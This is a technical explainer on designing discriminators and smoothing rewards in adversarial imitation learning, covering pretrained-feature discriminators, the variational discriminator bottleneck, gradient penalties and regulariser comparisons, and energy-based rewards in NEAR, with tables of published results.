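Removing a useful input can also ruin the reward. Peng and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to copy recorded human movements, and gave the discriminator a phase variable, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the movement had progressed. Without it, a pose from the end of a backflip could earn full reward at the start. Agents trained without the phase variable did worst overall, although leaving it out made little difference for simple skills such as running. The best discriminator, whose weights changed with the phase, beat an ordinary network of similar size that also received the phase as input, so a discriminator's structure can matter as well as its size.

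A more expressive discriminator may even overfit less. *DiffAIL* (2023) builds its discriminator from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. The researchers trained this discriminator and GAIL's on four expert trajectories, then tested them on 36 others. The diffusion discriminator scored more of the unseen data at 0.5 or above than GAIL's did. This suggests better generalisation, but the test used only expert data, so a discriminator that gave everything 0.5 would also pass.

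### Random and pretrained features

Designers can also fix most of the discriminator in advance. The fixed part turns each input into a list of numbers, and training adjusts only a small classifier that takes those numbers as input.

The features can be random, such as cos(ωa + b) with ω and b drawn at random once and then frozen. In the obstacle example, this feature's average is cos ω × cos b for the expert and cos b for the agent. These averages differ for almost any ω and b, so a linear classifier can usually distinguish the agent from the expert using one random feature, which it could not do using only the raw action.

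The larger ω is, the more the feature can change in response to a small difference in its input. If the expert moves at a speed of 2 and the agent at 1.9, a feature with ω = 1 changes by at most 0.1, whereas one with ω = 30 can change by nearly its full range of 2. Keeping ω small therefore makes it harder for the classifier to give behaviour close to the expert's as low a reward as behaviour far from it. Such features approximate the kernel functions for which *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* proves that GAIL generalises. Their weakness is that they treat all inputs alike, so in an image the background counts as much as the object.

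A pretrained network can provide more selective features. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, used one to improve flow-matching models, which turn random noise into an image through many small steps. These models learn to predict the direction of each step, but a small error can still produce a malformed hand or face. Their method, discriminator-guided reinforcement learning, trains a discriminator to separate real images from the model's own and uses its logit as a reward.

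The logit is a natural choice here. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from the original model, where λ sets the weight of the reward. The best possible model then has

p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) × exp(λ r(x)).

With λ = 1 and r = log(p_real/p_old), the right-hand side equals p_real. For instance, if a type of image makes up 3 per cent of real images but 1 per cent of the model's, its reward is log 3, and training triples its frequency.

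Estimating this ratio from raw images is difficult, and a discriminator can separate the two sets by artefacts unrelated to visible quality. Beltran-Velez and colleagues therefore passed every image through DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, and kept its parameters fixed. They trained a linear classifier on the resulting features and the image's category. In theory, the new model matches the distribution of features in real images with the smallest possible change to the original model. Images with identical features get the same reward, so the method does not change their relative frequencies.

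They compared four discriminators on REPA, one of the image generators in the study:

- a linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features;
- a small neural network on the same frozen features;
- DINOv2 with its parameters trained further;
- a network with DINOv2's architecture trained from scratch.

At λ = 1, the two discriminators with frozen features did best, and about equally well. The one trained from scratch did worst, although it classified 95 per cent of held-out images correctly. It had probably found genuine but unimportant differences between real and generated images. Overfitting can't explain its poor result, since it worked well on new images.

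The choice of features mattered just as much. The researchers measured results by the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and spreads of image features and is lower when generated images match real ones more closely. Measured in DINOv2's features, REPA's distance started at 159. A discriminator on DINOv2 features lowered it to 58, and one on features from SigLIP, a network trained on images and captions, lowered it to 87. Features from InceptionV3, an older network trained only to classify images, lowered it only to 151. Even when the distance was measured in InceptionV3's features, the discriminator on DINOv2 features did better than the one on InceptionV3 features.

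Once the researchers had tuned λ, the method improved results for all 16 combinations of generator and evaluation features, across four image generators. For the generator SiT, the distance fell from 9.38 to 2.62 in InceptionV3's features and from 88.2 to 19.3 in those of DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2. Scores from four models of human preference also rose, though none of these models were used in training. The gains were smaller when the generators used guidance, a common adjustment during sampling that makes images fit their category better. With guidance, 14 of the 16 combinations improved, but SiT's distance in InceptionV3's features rose from 1.50 to 1.78.

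These results don't carry over directly to robots or language models. The training algorithm uses the gradient of the reward with respect to the image, which policy-gradient methods don't use. The discriminator also trained only once, against the original generator, so the results don't cover a discriminator that is retrained as the agent changes. The method can't correct flaws that the frozen features don't capture.

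### The variational discriminator bottleneck

Fixed features require the designer to decide in advance which differences should count. The variational discriminator bottleneck, which Peng and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead limits how much information the discriminator can use, and the discriminator learns during training which information to keep.

The discriminator consists of an encoder and a linear classifier with a sigmoid. The encoder converts each input x into a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x), then draws a random code u from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. The classifier computes D(u) from the code alone. The restriction applies to the mutual information between x and u, which measures how much the code reveals about the input.

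Mutual information is the average KL divergence between the code's distribution for one input and its distribution over all inputs. The second distribution is hard to calculate, so the method replaces it with a standard normal distribution, r(u). The average divergence can only grow as a result, because

average KL(code for x, r) = mutual information + KL(code over all inputs, r),

and the last term is never negative. Keeping the left-hand side below a budget I_c therefore keeps the mutual information below I_c too. For each dimension of the code, the divergence is

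½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

The encoder thus pays for placing codes far from zero and for making their spread very small. The full loss is

−E_expert[log D(u)] − E_agent[log(1 − D(u))] + β × (average KL − I_c),

where the average KL covers equal numbers of expert and agent inputs. The multiplier β sets the price of information. After each gradient step on the encoder and classifier, the algorithm updates it:

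β ← max(0, β + α × (average KL − I_c)).

If the codes contain more information than the budget allows, β rises and the encoder has to compress more. If they contain less, β falls, but never below zero. β changes slowly with the published step size α = 10⁻⁵, since exceeding the budget by 2 raises it by 0.00002 per update.

Suppose the code is one-dimensional, and the encoder gives every expert input a mean of m and every agent input a mean of −m, with a standard deviation of 1. The divergence is then m²/2, so a budget of 0.5 allows m = 1. The two bell curves overlap, so the best classifier, D(u) = sigmoid(2u), is right for 84 per cent of codes. It outputs 0.88 at the expert mean and 0.12 at the agent mean. With a budget of 0.05, m is only 0.32, and the best classifier's outputs at the two means are 0.55 and 0.45. Without a budget, m could be 100, and the noise would make no difference.

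Other encoders can use the same budget more efficiently, but information theory limits how accurate the classifier can be with any of them. Half the inputs come from the expert and half from the agent, so identifying the source without error takes one bit of information. The code can't contain more information about the source than it does about the input, so a budget below one bit makes perfect separation impossible. The formula above uses natural logarithms, in which one bit is 0.69, so the usual budget of 0.5 is 0.72 bits. By Fano's inequality, which relates missing information to errors, a classifier with that budget is right at most 95 per cent of the time.

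In the two-cluster example from Peng and colleagues, shrinking the budget turned the sharp boundary into a gradual slope that reached points far from the original boundary.

The agent's reward is −log(1 − D(μ(x))), where D is the discriminator and μ(x) is the mean of the code for x. Using the mean instead of a random draw keeps the bottleneck from adding noise to the reward. The discriminator's scores still stay moderate because it is trained on noisy codes.

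### A lower bound on the gradient

An appendix to the same paper proves that the bottleneck keeps part of a GAN generator's gradient from vanishing. The gradient is a sum of terms that pull the code of a generated sample towards the codes of real samples and push it away from those of other generated samples. Each term has a weight that depends on how likely one sample's code is under the distribution for another. Without a budget, codes can lie so far apart that these weights are practically zero. With a budget, their means can't be far apart, and each likelihood exceeds

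C(I_c) = exp(−4I_c × exp(2I_c/K + 1) − (K/2) log(4I_c/K + 2) − (K/2) log 2π),

where K is the number of dimensions in the code.

This guarantee is weak in practice. In the paper's motion experiments, with K = 128 and I_c = 0.5, C is about 10⁻⁷³. Probability densities in 128 dimensions are always tiny (a standard normal peaks at about 10⁻⁵¹), so this figure isn't the size of the gradient. The proof also assumes that every input stays within the budget, but the algorithm enforces the budget only on average.

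Although C rises as the budget shrinks, the bound covers only the weights, so a higher C doesn't make the smallest budget best. As the budget approaches zero, all the codes become identical, D approaches 1/2 everywhere, and the agent again receives a constant reward. The theorem also doesn't cover policy-gradient agents, so the evidence that the bottleneck helps them comes from experiments.

### Experiments with the bottleneck

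Peng and colleagues combined GAIL with the bottleneck and called the result variational adversarial imitation learning (VAIL). They tested it on a simulated humanoid that learned each skill from a single recording of a human actor, equivalent to about 100 samples. The table gives the average error in joint angles, in radians, over three training runs.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
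|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL, noise on inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL, noise on last hidden layer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| VAIL | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| VAIL, gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

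VAIL cut GAIL's error by more than half on every skill except running, which was already easy. Adding a gradient penalty to VAIL brought its error close to that of policies trained with the hand-designed reward. Policies trained to copy an expert's actions directly had errors between 2.6 and 3.0, even with 10,000 samples.

Plain noise helped much less. On the dance task, GAIL's discriminator soon separated expert from agent almost perfectly, even with noise on its inputs. A discriminator with a random code but no budget took longer to do so. With the budget, accuracy settled near 80 per cent. According to the paper, a network can learn an internal representation large enough to make fixed noise irrelevant, but the budget penalises such a representation.

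Adjusting the penalty weight β during training to meet the information limit gave the best results. With β fixed at a low value, the results were no better than GAIL's. A high fixed value sped up early learning but led to worse final performance.

In a harder test, a two-dimensional walker had to learn to run from a video of 64 by 64 pixels. It learned to run with VAIL, but not with GAIL or with a reward based on the pixel difference between the video and the walker's own image. The video showed a simulated character, so it lacked the changing light and backgrounds of real footage.

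The third experiment tested whether the learned reward would work in a new environment. The researchers added the bottleneck to AIRL, learned a reward in one maze, and used it to train a new agent in the mirror image of that maze. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the true return over five runs.

| Method | C-shaped maze | S-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
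| AIRL, gradient penalty | −9.1 ± 0.4 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| Random code, no budget | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| Bottleneck | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| Bottleneck, gradient penalty | −9.2 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

In the simpler maze, a gradient penalty alone worked as well as the bottleneck. In the S-shaped maze, only combining the two reliably matched the expert. There, a random code with no limit on information produced most of the gain that the bottleneck did alone, and the difference between their scores (62 and 74) is well within the spread of the runs.

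These were strong results for 2018, but they come from one research group and few training runs. There is little later evidence. *Imitation by Predicting Observations* reports that its observation-only version of GAIL needed regularisation to perform adequately on many tasks, so it used a gradient penalty and a bottleneck with a strictly enforced budget. Chirra and colleagues' 2025 comparison of five regularisation settings didn't include a bottleneck. Unity offers one that is off by default. It advises users to turn it on if imitation is unstable or the agent can't learn the task, and warns that it increases training time.

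### Choosing a capacity

A few measurements can show whether to raise or lower the discriminator's capacity, though no formula gives the right capacity for a task. To make them, the designer needs some demonstrations that the discriminator never trains on and a few recordings of clearly wrong behaviour, such as standing still.

| Measurement | Capacity probably too high | Capacity probably too low |
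|---|---|---|
| Accuracy during training | Quickly reaches almost 100% and stays there | Stays near 50% while the agent performs badly |
| Scores of the agent's attempts | Nearly all close to 0 | Nearly all close to 0.5 |
| Scores of unused demonstrations | Far below those of the training demonstrations | About the same as the agent's |
| Training to separate demonstrations from clearly wrong behaviour | Succeeds | Fails |

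The agent receives an almost constant reward in both cases, so its problem can't be identified from low reward variance alone. The discriminator's accuracy is ambiguous too. It should be near 50 per cent when the agent has matched the expert, and high when the agent has just started. But high accuracy later in training doesn't prove that the agent is bad, as the retrained discriminators in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* showed.

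In the Klask experiment, the discriminator gave the agent a weak signal. Its accuracy was 55 to 60 per cent, and its average loss per example was 0.68, compared with 0.69 for guessing. When Sohm and colleagues varied only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator correctly scored shorter distances as more expert-like, but the scores all fell between 0.50 and 0.52. The agent learned to hover passively near the centre of the board.

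A larger network might not have solved this. The researchers had paused the discriminator's training whenever it recognised more than 75 per cent of the agent's samples, which may have kept it weak. They also caution that, because the expert and agent had different action limits, they cannot attribute the agent's failure to the narrow range of scores. Before enlarging a discriminator, it is therefore worth checking whether it has trained for long enough and whether the expert and agent have the same action limits.

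If capacity is too high, the first step that takes the least compute is to find the input that lets the discriminator identify the agent. Removing one input at a time and retraining the discriminator on stored data will often reveal it, without any further reinforcement learning. This also exposes the problem in a discriminator that passes its test on held-out data, as the one trained from scratch on images did. If no single input is responsible, the designer can try a smaller network or, for images, a linear classifier on pretrained features.

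An information budget is useful when the designer can't specify which details are irrelevant. Peng and colleagues used budgets of 0.5 for the humanoid and the C-shaped maze, 0.05 for the S-shaped maze, and 0.1 to 0.2 for generating images. These values are starting points for a search. After each reduction, the designer should repeat the test with clearly wrong behaviour, because a budget that is too small can make the discriminator miss it, as the linear one did in the obstacle example.

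## Smoothing the reward function

Even a discriminator of suitable capacity can give very different scores to neighbouring inputs. Smoothing limits how steeply the score can change. The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A function f has a Lipschitz constant of at most k if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k × ‖x − y‖

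for every pair of inputs x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them.

In the earlier example, where the expert moves at speed 2 and the agent at 1.9, an unrestricted discriminator can output 0.99 for the expert and 0.01 for the agent. If the discriminator's slope can't exceed 1, the two outputs can differ by at most 0.1, for example 0.55 and 0.45, so the agent gets most of the reward that perfect imitation would bring.

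### A limit on steepness doesn't create a slope

A constant function has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so it is as smooth as possible, but it is useless as a reward. A discriminator that tells the agent from the expert can have the same problem. Suppose the agent moves at speeds near 0, the expert moves at 5, and the slope of D can't exceed 1. D can then stay at 0 up to a speed of 4 and climb to 1 between 4 and 5. This discriminator classifies perfectly and stays within the slope limit, but the agent gets the same reward at every speed it reaches.

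The limit forces a slope on the agent's side only if it is tight enough to interfere with classification. With a limit of 0.1, D can rise by at most 0.5 between the two speeds. The loss is then lowest when D outputs 0.25 for the agent and 0.75 for the expert, so D must rise steadily from the agent's speed to the expert's.

Limiting the slope of the logit has this effect at any distance. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the two logits move apart, so training makes the logit as steep as the limit allows. With a limit of 1, the logit rises in a straight line from −2.5 for the agent to 2.5 for the expert. The steepness k in the earlier one-dimensional example was such a limit.

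### Gradient penalty

A gradient penalty adds a term to the discriminator's loss that depends on its slope with respect to the input:

total loss = L(D) + λ × E[(‖∇D(x)‖ − k)²].

Here x is a state-action pair, the gradient ∇D(x) gives how fast D changes with each number in x, k is the target length of the gradient, and λ is the penalty's weight. If the gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, and with k = 1 and λ = 10 the penalty at that point is 10 × (5 − 1)² = 160.

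This version penalises slopes below k as well as slopes above it. A one-sided version, max(0, ‖∇D(x)‖ − k)², penalises only slopes above k. Blondé and colleagues tried both in actor-critic imitation learning and got similar results, so an upper limit on the slope was enough.

No algorithm can check the slope at every possible input, so the designer has to choose where to apply the penalty. Blondé and colleagues compared three choices:

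- Interpolation, which comes from a GAN variant called WGAN-GP, draws one expert pair and one agent pair and picks a random point on the straight line between them.
- DRAGAN adds random noise to an expert pair.
- NAGARD, their own mirror image of DRAGAN, adds random noise to an agent pair.

Interpolation generally led to higher returns and steadier training. Blondé and colleagues suggest that it smooths the reward along the path the agent needs to follow, so that rewards increase gradually towards the expert's behaviour. The sampled points also move closer together as the agent approaches the expert. The other two methods, DRAGAN and NAGARD, add noise with a fixed variance of 10, although the observations only range from −5 to 5, so they apply much of the penalty to inputs that the agent will never visit again. The noise is so wide that both methods cover nearly the same region, which would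 explain why they performed alike.

When the target slope k is 0, the penalty pushes the discriminator towards a constant, and the agent learned poorly unless λ was very small.

### Other ways to smooth a classifier

Spectral normalisation limits the steepness of the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which can stretch the input by at most a factor equal to the matrix's largest singular value. Three layers that each stretch by a factor of up to 4 can together produce a slope of 64. Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its largest singular value, so no layer can stretch its input by a factor of more than 1. Common activation functions such as ReLU and tanh don't stretch their inputs either, so the slope of the logit is at most 1 everywhere, not just at sampled points.

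The actual slope can be far below 1, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. Too little slope may be one reason GAIL's reward did so badly with spectral normalisation in Chirra and colleagues' comparison.

Adding noise to the discriminator's inputs penalises steepness indirectly. If a linear function wx has to predict y from an input with noise of standard deviation σ, its average squared error is

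(y − wx)² + σ²w².

The noise therefore has the same effect as a penalty on the squared slope. Blondé and colleagues derive a similar result for general functions and small noise. With the cross-entropy loss, the same calculation gives a penalty on the logit's squared slope, weighted by D(1 − D). At D = 0.001, this weight is 250 times smaller than at the decision boundary, so small noise does little to smooth a discriminator that is already confident.

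Label smoothing replaces the expert's label of 1 with a less certain value. Blondé and colleagues drew it at random between 0.7 and 1.2, which averages 0.95. The best possible discriminator is then D = 0.95 × p_expert/(p_expert + p_agent). D can't exceed 0.95, but it is still 0 for behaviour that only the agent shows, so this version doesn't prevent saturation there. Smoothing the agent's labels as well would keep D above 0. Label smoothing limits the range of D but not its slope, so D can still jump from one end of the range to the other with a tiny change in input.

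Mixup trains the discriminator on blends of two examples and blends their labels in the same proportion. A point a quarter of the way from an agent pair to an expert pair gets the label 0.25. Unlike a limit on steepness, mixup directly trains the discriminator's output to rise gradually between the agent and the expert.

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, and smaller weights usually give the reward function a gentler slope. Dropout keeps the network from relying on any single input or hidden unit to separate the agent from the expert.

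### How peaks pass from the reward to the policy

Blondé and colleagues argue that steep rewards do the most harm in actor-critic methods, where a peak can affect the critic and then the policy. The critic learns to predict the reward plus γ times its own estimate for the next step. A narrow peak around an overfitted demonstration therefore enters the critic's training targets, and any error the critic makes near the peak spreads to the states that lead there. The policy can then get stuck on the peak or overshoot it.

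Methods that add up the actual rewards of a whole attempt don't reuse the critic's estimates in this way. Blondé and colleagues also expect a single peak to matter less in a long sum. For the same reason, they trained their critic on sums of several rewards instead of one reward at a time.

They also derived a limit on the steepness of the action value Q. It assumes that the environment and the policy are deterministic and differentiable, and that the slope of the reward never exceeds δ. Let A be the largest rate at which the next state changes with the current state and action, and B the largest rate at which the policy's action changes with the state. The published result is that the slope of Q is at most

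δ/√(1 − γ²C), where C = A² × max(1, B²),

provided that γ²C is less than 1.

The proof wrongly replaces the squared length of a sum of slopes with the sum of their squared lengths, which omits the cross terms. The published limit fails, for example, when the state s never changes, the policy ignores it, and the reward is δs. In that case Q = δs/(1 − γ), so for γ = 0.99 its slope is 100δ, while the published limit is 7.1δ.

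The triangle inequality gives a correct version. A small change in the state grows by a factor of at most G = A√(1 + B²) per step, so the reward t steps ahead adds at most δ(γG)^t to the slope of Q. If γG is less than 1, the total is at most

δ/(1 − γG).

This limit equals 100δ in the case above. With γ = 0.99 and G = 0.9, it is about 9δ. If G is 1.05 instead, the limit is about 1,200δ for an episode of 100 steps and 59,000δ for one of 200 steps. Blondé and colleagues call this growth compounding variations, and their main qualitative point still holds after the correction. Smoothing the reward lowers δ and so lowers the limit in proportion, but it can't stop the growth caused by an unstable environment or an abrupt policy.

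Blondé and colleagues propose an extension of their method that multiplies the reward by a constant below 1. This also lowers δ, but it shrinks the useful differences between actions by the same factor.

The reward formula also affects δ. Blondé and colleagues penalise the slope of D, but the agent receives −log(1 − D), whose slope is that of D divided by 1 − D. As long as D stays below 0.5, this reward is at most twice as steep as D. If the reward is log D, the divisor is D, so at D = 0.001 the reward can be 1,000 times as steep as D. Blondé and colleagues give this as the reason log D did badly in their tests. The negative sign of log D may matter as much, since in most of their tasks the agent can avoid further negative rewards by falling, which ends the episode early.

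### Experiments with and without a gradient penalty

Blondé and colleagues tested these ideas on six simulated control tasks, from balancing a double pendulum to making a humanoid walk. Their algorithm combined GAIL with a DDPG-style actor and critic and reused past experience. It usually learned from ten demonstrations, each subsampled to about 50 state-action pairs. Each experiment used five random seeds and ran for a fixed 12 or 48 hours.

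Without a gradient penalty, the agents earned almost no reward on any task except the pendulum. Spectral normalisation helped slightly, and adding label smoothing to it helped much more, but the agents still fell far short of the expert. With a gradient penalty, they came close to the expert's performance, and adding label smoothing then helped very little.

The researchers also measured how well the discriminator's slope stayed within the limit k at the state-action pairs the agent visited. Their score, exp(−max(0, ‖∇D‖ − k)²), is 1 if the slope is within the limit, 0.37 if it exceeds the limit by 1, and 0.02 if it exceeds the limit by 2.

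| Gradient penalty | Slope score |
|---|---|
| None | Near 0 |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.001 | Mostly near 0 |
| DRAGAN or NAGARD, λ = 10 | 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the task |
| Interpolation, λ = 1 | 1 or slightly below |
| Interpolation, λ = 10 | 1 |

Settings with higher slope scores also produced higher returns. This supports the link between smoothness and performance, but a constant discriminator would also score 1, so the measure can't show whether a reward is informative.

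The result for spectral normalisation is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that a smooth reward is sufficient. If spectral normalisation covers every layer, the logit's slope is at most 1 and the slope of D is at most 0.25, well below the gradient penalty's target limit of 1. Yet agents trained with it did badly. Either the discriminator was too flat or some other setting was unsuitable, and in both cases limiting the slope wasn't enough.

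Three further tests help to show where smoothing matters. In the first, the researchers removed the gradient penalty from GAIL's original on-policy form, which trains only on fresh experience and doesn't use a critic that learns from its own estimates. Those agents still reached peak performance, so the penalty was essential only for the actor-critic version. In the on-policy version, the penalty slowed learning on Ant and HalfCheetah but sped it up on Hopper, Walker2d and especially Humanoid.

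Smoothing the critic was not enough without also smoothing the reward. All the actor-critic agents used target policy smoothing, which adds noise to the action in the critic's training target and so penalises the critic's slope with respect to the action. They still failed without the gradient penalty on the reward.

In the third test, the actor followed the reward's gradient as well as the critic's whenever the two pointed in similar directions. This did not help, because the two gradients almost never agreed. A smooth reward therefore seems to help by making the critic's task easier rather than by giving the actor a useful gradient.

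### A comparison of seven regularisers

Orsini and colleagues reached a more moderate conclusion in 2021 after training over 500,000 agents on ten combinations of task and demonstrations, including three tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand. They chose random values for dozens of settings for each agent instead of changing one setting at a time. For each regulariser, they reported the 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly what a practitioner could expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

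Spectral normalisation did best overall. Gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were close behind, although dropout and weight decay come from ordinary supervised learning and neither targets the slope directly. The ranking stayed the same when each regulariser used its own best settings:

| Regulariser | Best setting |
|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Largest singular value of 1 in each layer (the only value tested) |
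| Gradient penalty | k = 1 and λ = 1 |
| Dropout | Switch off 50% of inputs and 75% of hidden units |
| Weight decay | Coefficient of 10, far above usual values |
| Mixup | Blending proportion drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 |
| Entropy bonus, which rewards outputs near 0.5 | Weight of about 0.03 |

The seventh regulariser, PUGAIL, treats the agent's data as unlabelled because some of it may already resemble the expert's. It did better than spectral normalisation on the two tasks with human demonstrations, but in Blondé and colleagues' experiments it levelled off at a return of about 1,000 on Hopper, where the expert scored 4,112.

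On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, four of the six tasks that Blondé and colleagues used, regularisation brought little or no benefit once the other settings were good. A gradient penalty therefore isn't strictly necessary for actor-critic imitation learning. Regularisation mattered more on Humanoid and the hand tasks, and most with human demonstrations, which have quirks that a discriminator can easily overfit. Smaller discriminators and lower learning rates also worked better with human demonstrations.

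The discriminator's learning rate explains part of the disagreement. Without a regulariser, the best learning rate was 10⁻⁶, at least a hundred times lower than the agent's best rate. With a gradient penalty, spectral normalisation, dropout, weight decay or mixup, the learning rate mattered much less. A discriminator that learns very slowly is unlikely to become steep or to memorise the demonstrations. Blondé and colleagues compared regularisers within one basic configuration, where an unregularised discriminator may have learned too fast.

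Blondé and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that dropout and weight decay also limit steepness indirectly. Weight decay keeps the weights small. Dropout at rate r, according to earlier work they cite, multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r. By that formula, the best dropout settings in the table would cut the slope of a network with one hidden layer to 0.5 × 0.25, or an eighth, of its original value. But the network can learn larger weights to compensate, and most software scales up the remaining units by 1/(1 − r), which cancels the reduction on average.

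The reply is plausible, but almost anything that constrains a network also makes it less steep, so good results with dropout can't show that smoothness is the cause. A stronger test would measure the slopes of the unregularised discriminators that worked well at low learning rates. If their slopes were steep, smoothness could not be a general requirement.

The two studies lead to similar practical advice. A designer can start with spectral normalisation or an interpolated gradient penalty, try λ = 1 and λ = 10, and tune the discriminator's learning rate at the same time. Dropout and weight decay are alternatives that need less compute and are worth testing.

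### Faster convergence without a smooth reward

A regulariser can also help by limiting the size of the reward. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, analysed the penalty

(α/2) × (ω × E_expert[r²] + (1 − ω) × E_agent[r²])

at each step of an episode, where α sets its strength and ω divides it between the expert's data and the agent's. They note that this penalty need not make the reward smooth. A reward that flips between 0.1 and −0.1 for neighbouring inputs is extremely steep but gets a small penalty, while a constant reward of 1 is perfectly smooth and gets a penalty 100 times larger.

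The penalty speeds up learning because it makes the choice of reward less sensitive to sampling errors. In the simplest case, the reward is a single number r between −1 and 1 that multiplies the difference m between the expert's average behaviour and the agent's. Without a penalty, the discriminator maximises rm by setting r to 1 if m is positive and −1 if m is negative. An error e in its estimate of m can give r the wrong sign, which leaves rm short of its maximum by up to 2|e|. With the penalty, the discriminator maximises rm − αr²/2 by setting r = m/α, and the same error leaves a shortfall of only e²/(2α). With N demonstrations, e is proportional to 1/√N, so the shortfall shrinks like 1/√N without the penalty and like 1/N with it.

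The full theorem covers tasks with many steps and an unknown environment. The algorithm also penalises the policy for drifting from a reference policy, which similarly reduces the effect of planning errors. With N expert demonstrations and K practice episodes, the error is of order 1/K + 1/N, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the expert's policy is stochastic. Halving the error then takes about twice as much data, compared with four times as much if the error were of order 1/√N.

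In this theorem, error means the gap in the regularised problem, which is how much could still be gained, with both penalties included, by choosing a better reward against the learned policy and a better policy against the learned reward. It isn't the difference between the expert's true return and the agent's. For that difference, earlier work proved that reaching an error of ε with a general policy class takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations when the expert acts randomly. The two results are compatible because the penalties change the problem the agent solves. Weaker penalties bring that problem closer to ordinary imitation, but the theorem's constants grow without limit as either penalty approaches zero.

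### Three tests of a discriminator

All the methods so far use a discriminator that changes during training. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* proposes replacing it with a fixed reward, and supports this with three tests of the discriminator in Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), the method from an earlier section that taught a simulated humanoid to walk.

The first test measured how much the reward varied for a fixed policy. The researchers stopped training the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples, continued to train the discriminator, and recorded the rewards it gave to many of the policy's attempts. The rewards varied widely, though less for policies with more training. The researchers regard this variation as a sign that the reward is unreliable. However, an agent needs some variation in reward to learn which attempts were better, and the test doesn't separate useful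 variation from noise.

The second test is the source of the earlier finding that the average score falls as inputs move away from the expert data. But at any given distance, the standard deviation was large compared with the average, so an agent that moved slightly closer to the expert could easily receive a lower reward. This is more direct evidence of a rough reward landscape.

The third test was the retraining experiment described earlier, in which a discriminator learned to separate the expert from a paused policy. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy within 75 iterations, and both its slope and its scores for the agent fell towards zero. The researchers say it is still unclear why adversarial methods work as well as they do despite this.

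### Replacing the classifier with an energy function

NEAR learns its reward from the expert's data alone, before reinforcement learning starts. It takes an expert sample x, which describes two consecutive states, and adds normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ to get a noisy sample x′. It then trains a network e so that its slope at x′ points back towards the original:

∇e(x′) ≈ (x − x′)/σ².

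Researchers call e an energy function. In NEAR, higher values mean that a sample is closer to the expert's data. If the expert always moved at a speed of 2, the ideal function would be −(x′ − 2)²/(2σ²), a parabola with its peak at 2. For an agent at a speed of 0, even a slight increase in speed would raise the reward. The training teaches the network a slope directly, which a limit on steepness doesn't do. With many expert samples, the ideal function is the logarithm of the expert's distribution after the noise has blurred it.

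Wider noise trains the network on behaviour further from the expert's, where an untrained agent starts, but blurs the details. NEAR therefore trains on 50 noise levels, from σ = 20 down to 0.01, each about 14 per cent narrower than the one before. Reinforcement learning then follows a procedure the researchers call annealing. It begins at the widest level, moves to the next narrower one when the agent's average reward has risen by a set percentage, and moves back if the reward falls by that percentage.

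The implementation uses one network for all levels and divides its output by σ, so changing the level rescales the reward without changing its shape. The algorithm then subtracts a recent average reward, divides by 10 and applies tanh, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the network's outputs for two samples differ by 1, their rewards before the subtraction differ by 0.05 at σ = 20 and by 100 at σ = 0.01. At narrow levels, tanh can therefore saturate and turn a smooth reward into something close to a threshold. This may contribute to the sudden drops in reward that the researchers often saw when the algorithm moved to a narrower level late in training.

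The researchers compared NEAR with AMP on six humanoid skills, training each method five times per skill. The AMP discriminator had a gradient penalty, so it was already a smoothed classifier. The table gives the average distance in metres between the agent's pose and the expert's, with the standard deviation over the runs.

| Skill | Expert recordings | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
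| Running | 26 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

The methods were about equally accurate on walking and running, but AMP was more accurate on the other four skills, especially those with a single recording. The researchers explain that NEAR has to model the whole distribution of the expert's behaviour, which is difficult with little data, while AMP's discriminator only has to tell two sets apart. NEAR's results also varied more between runs on most skills. On a measure of how smoothly the body moves, NEAR came closer to the expert on four of the six skills.

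Annealing made little difference to walking and running. For the crane pose, it reduced the average error from 1.38 to 0.94, but the five runs without annealing varied so much (standard deviation 0.8) that the size of the benefit is uncertain.

A fixed reward can also stop giving a useful signal as the agent improves. Blondé and colleagues tested random expert distillation, which likewise learns its reward from the demonstrations before training the policy. The agents' returns levelled off in every environment because the reward was almost the same for all behaviour that roughly resembled the expert's. A discriminator that keeps training can still find differences between such behaviour and the expert's.

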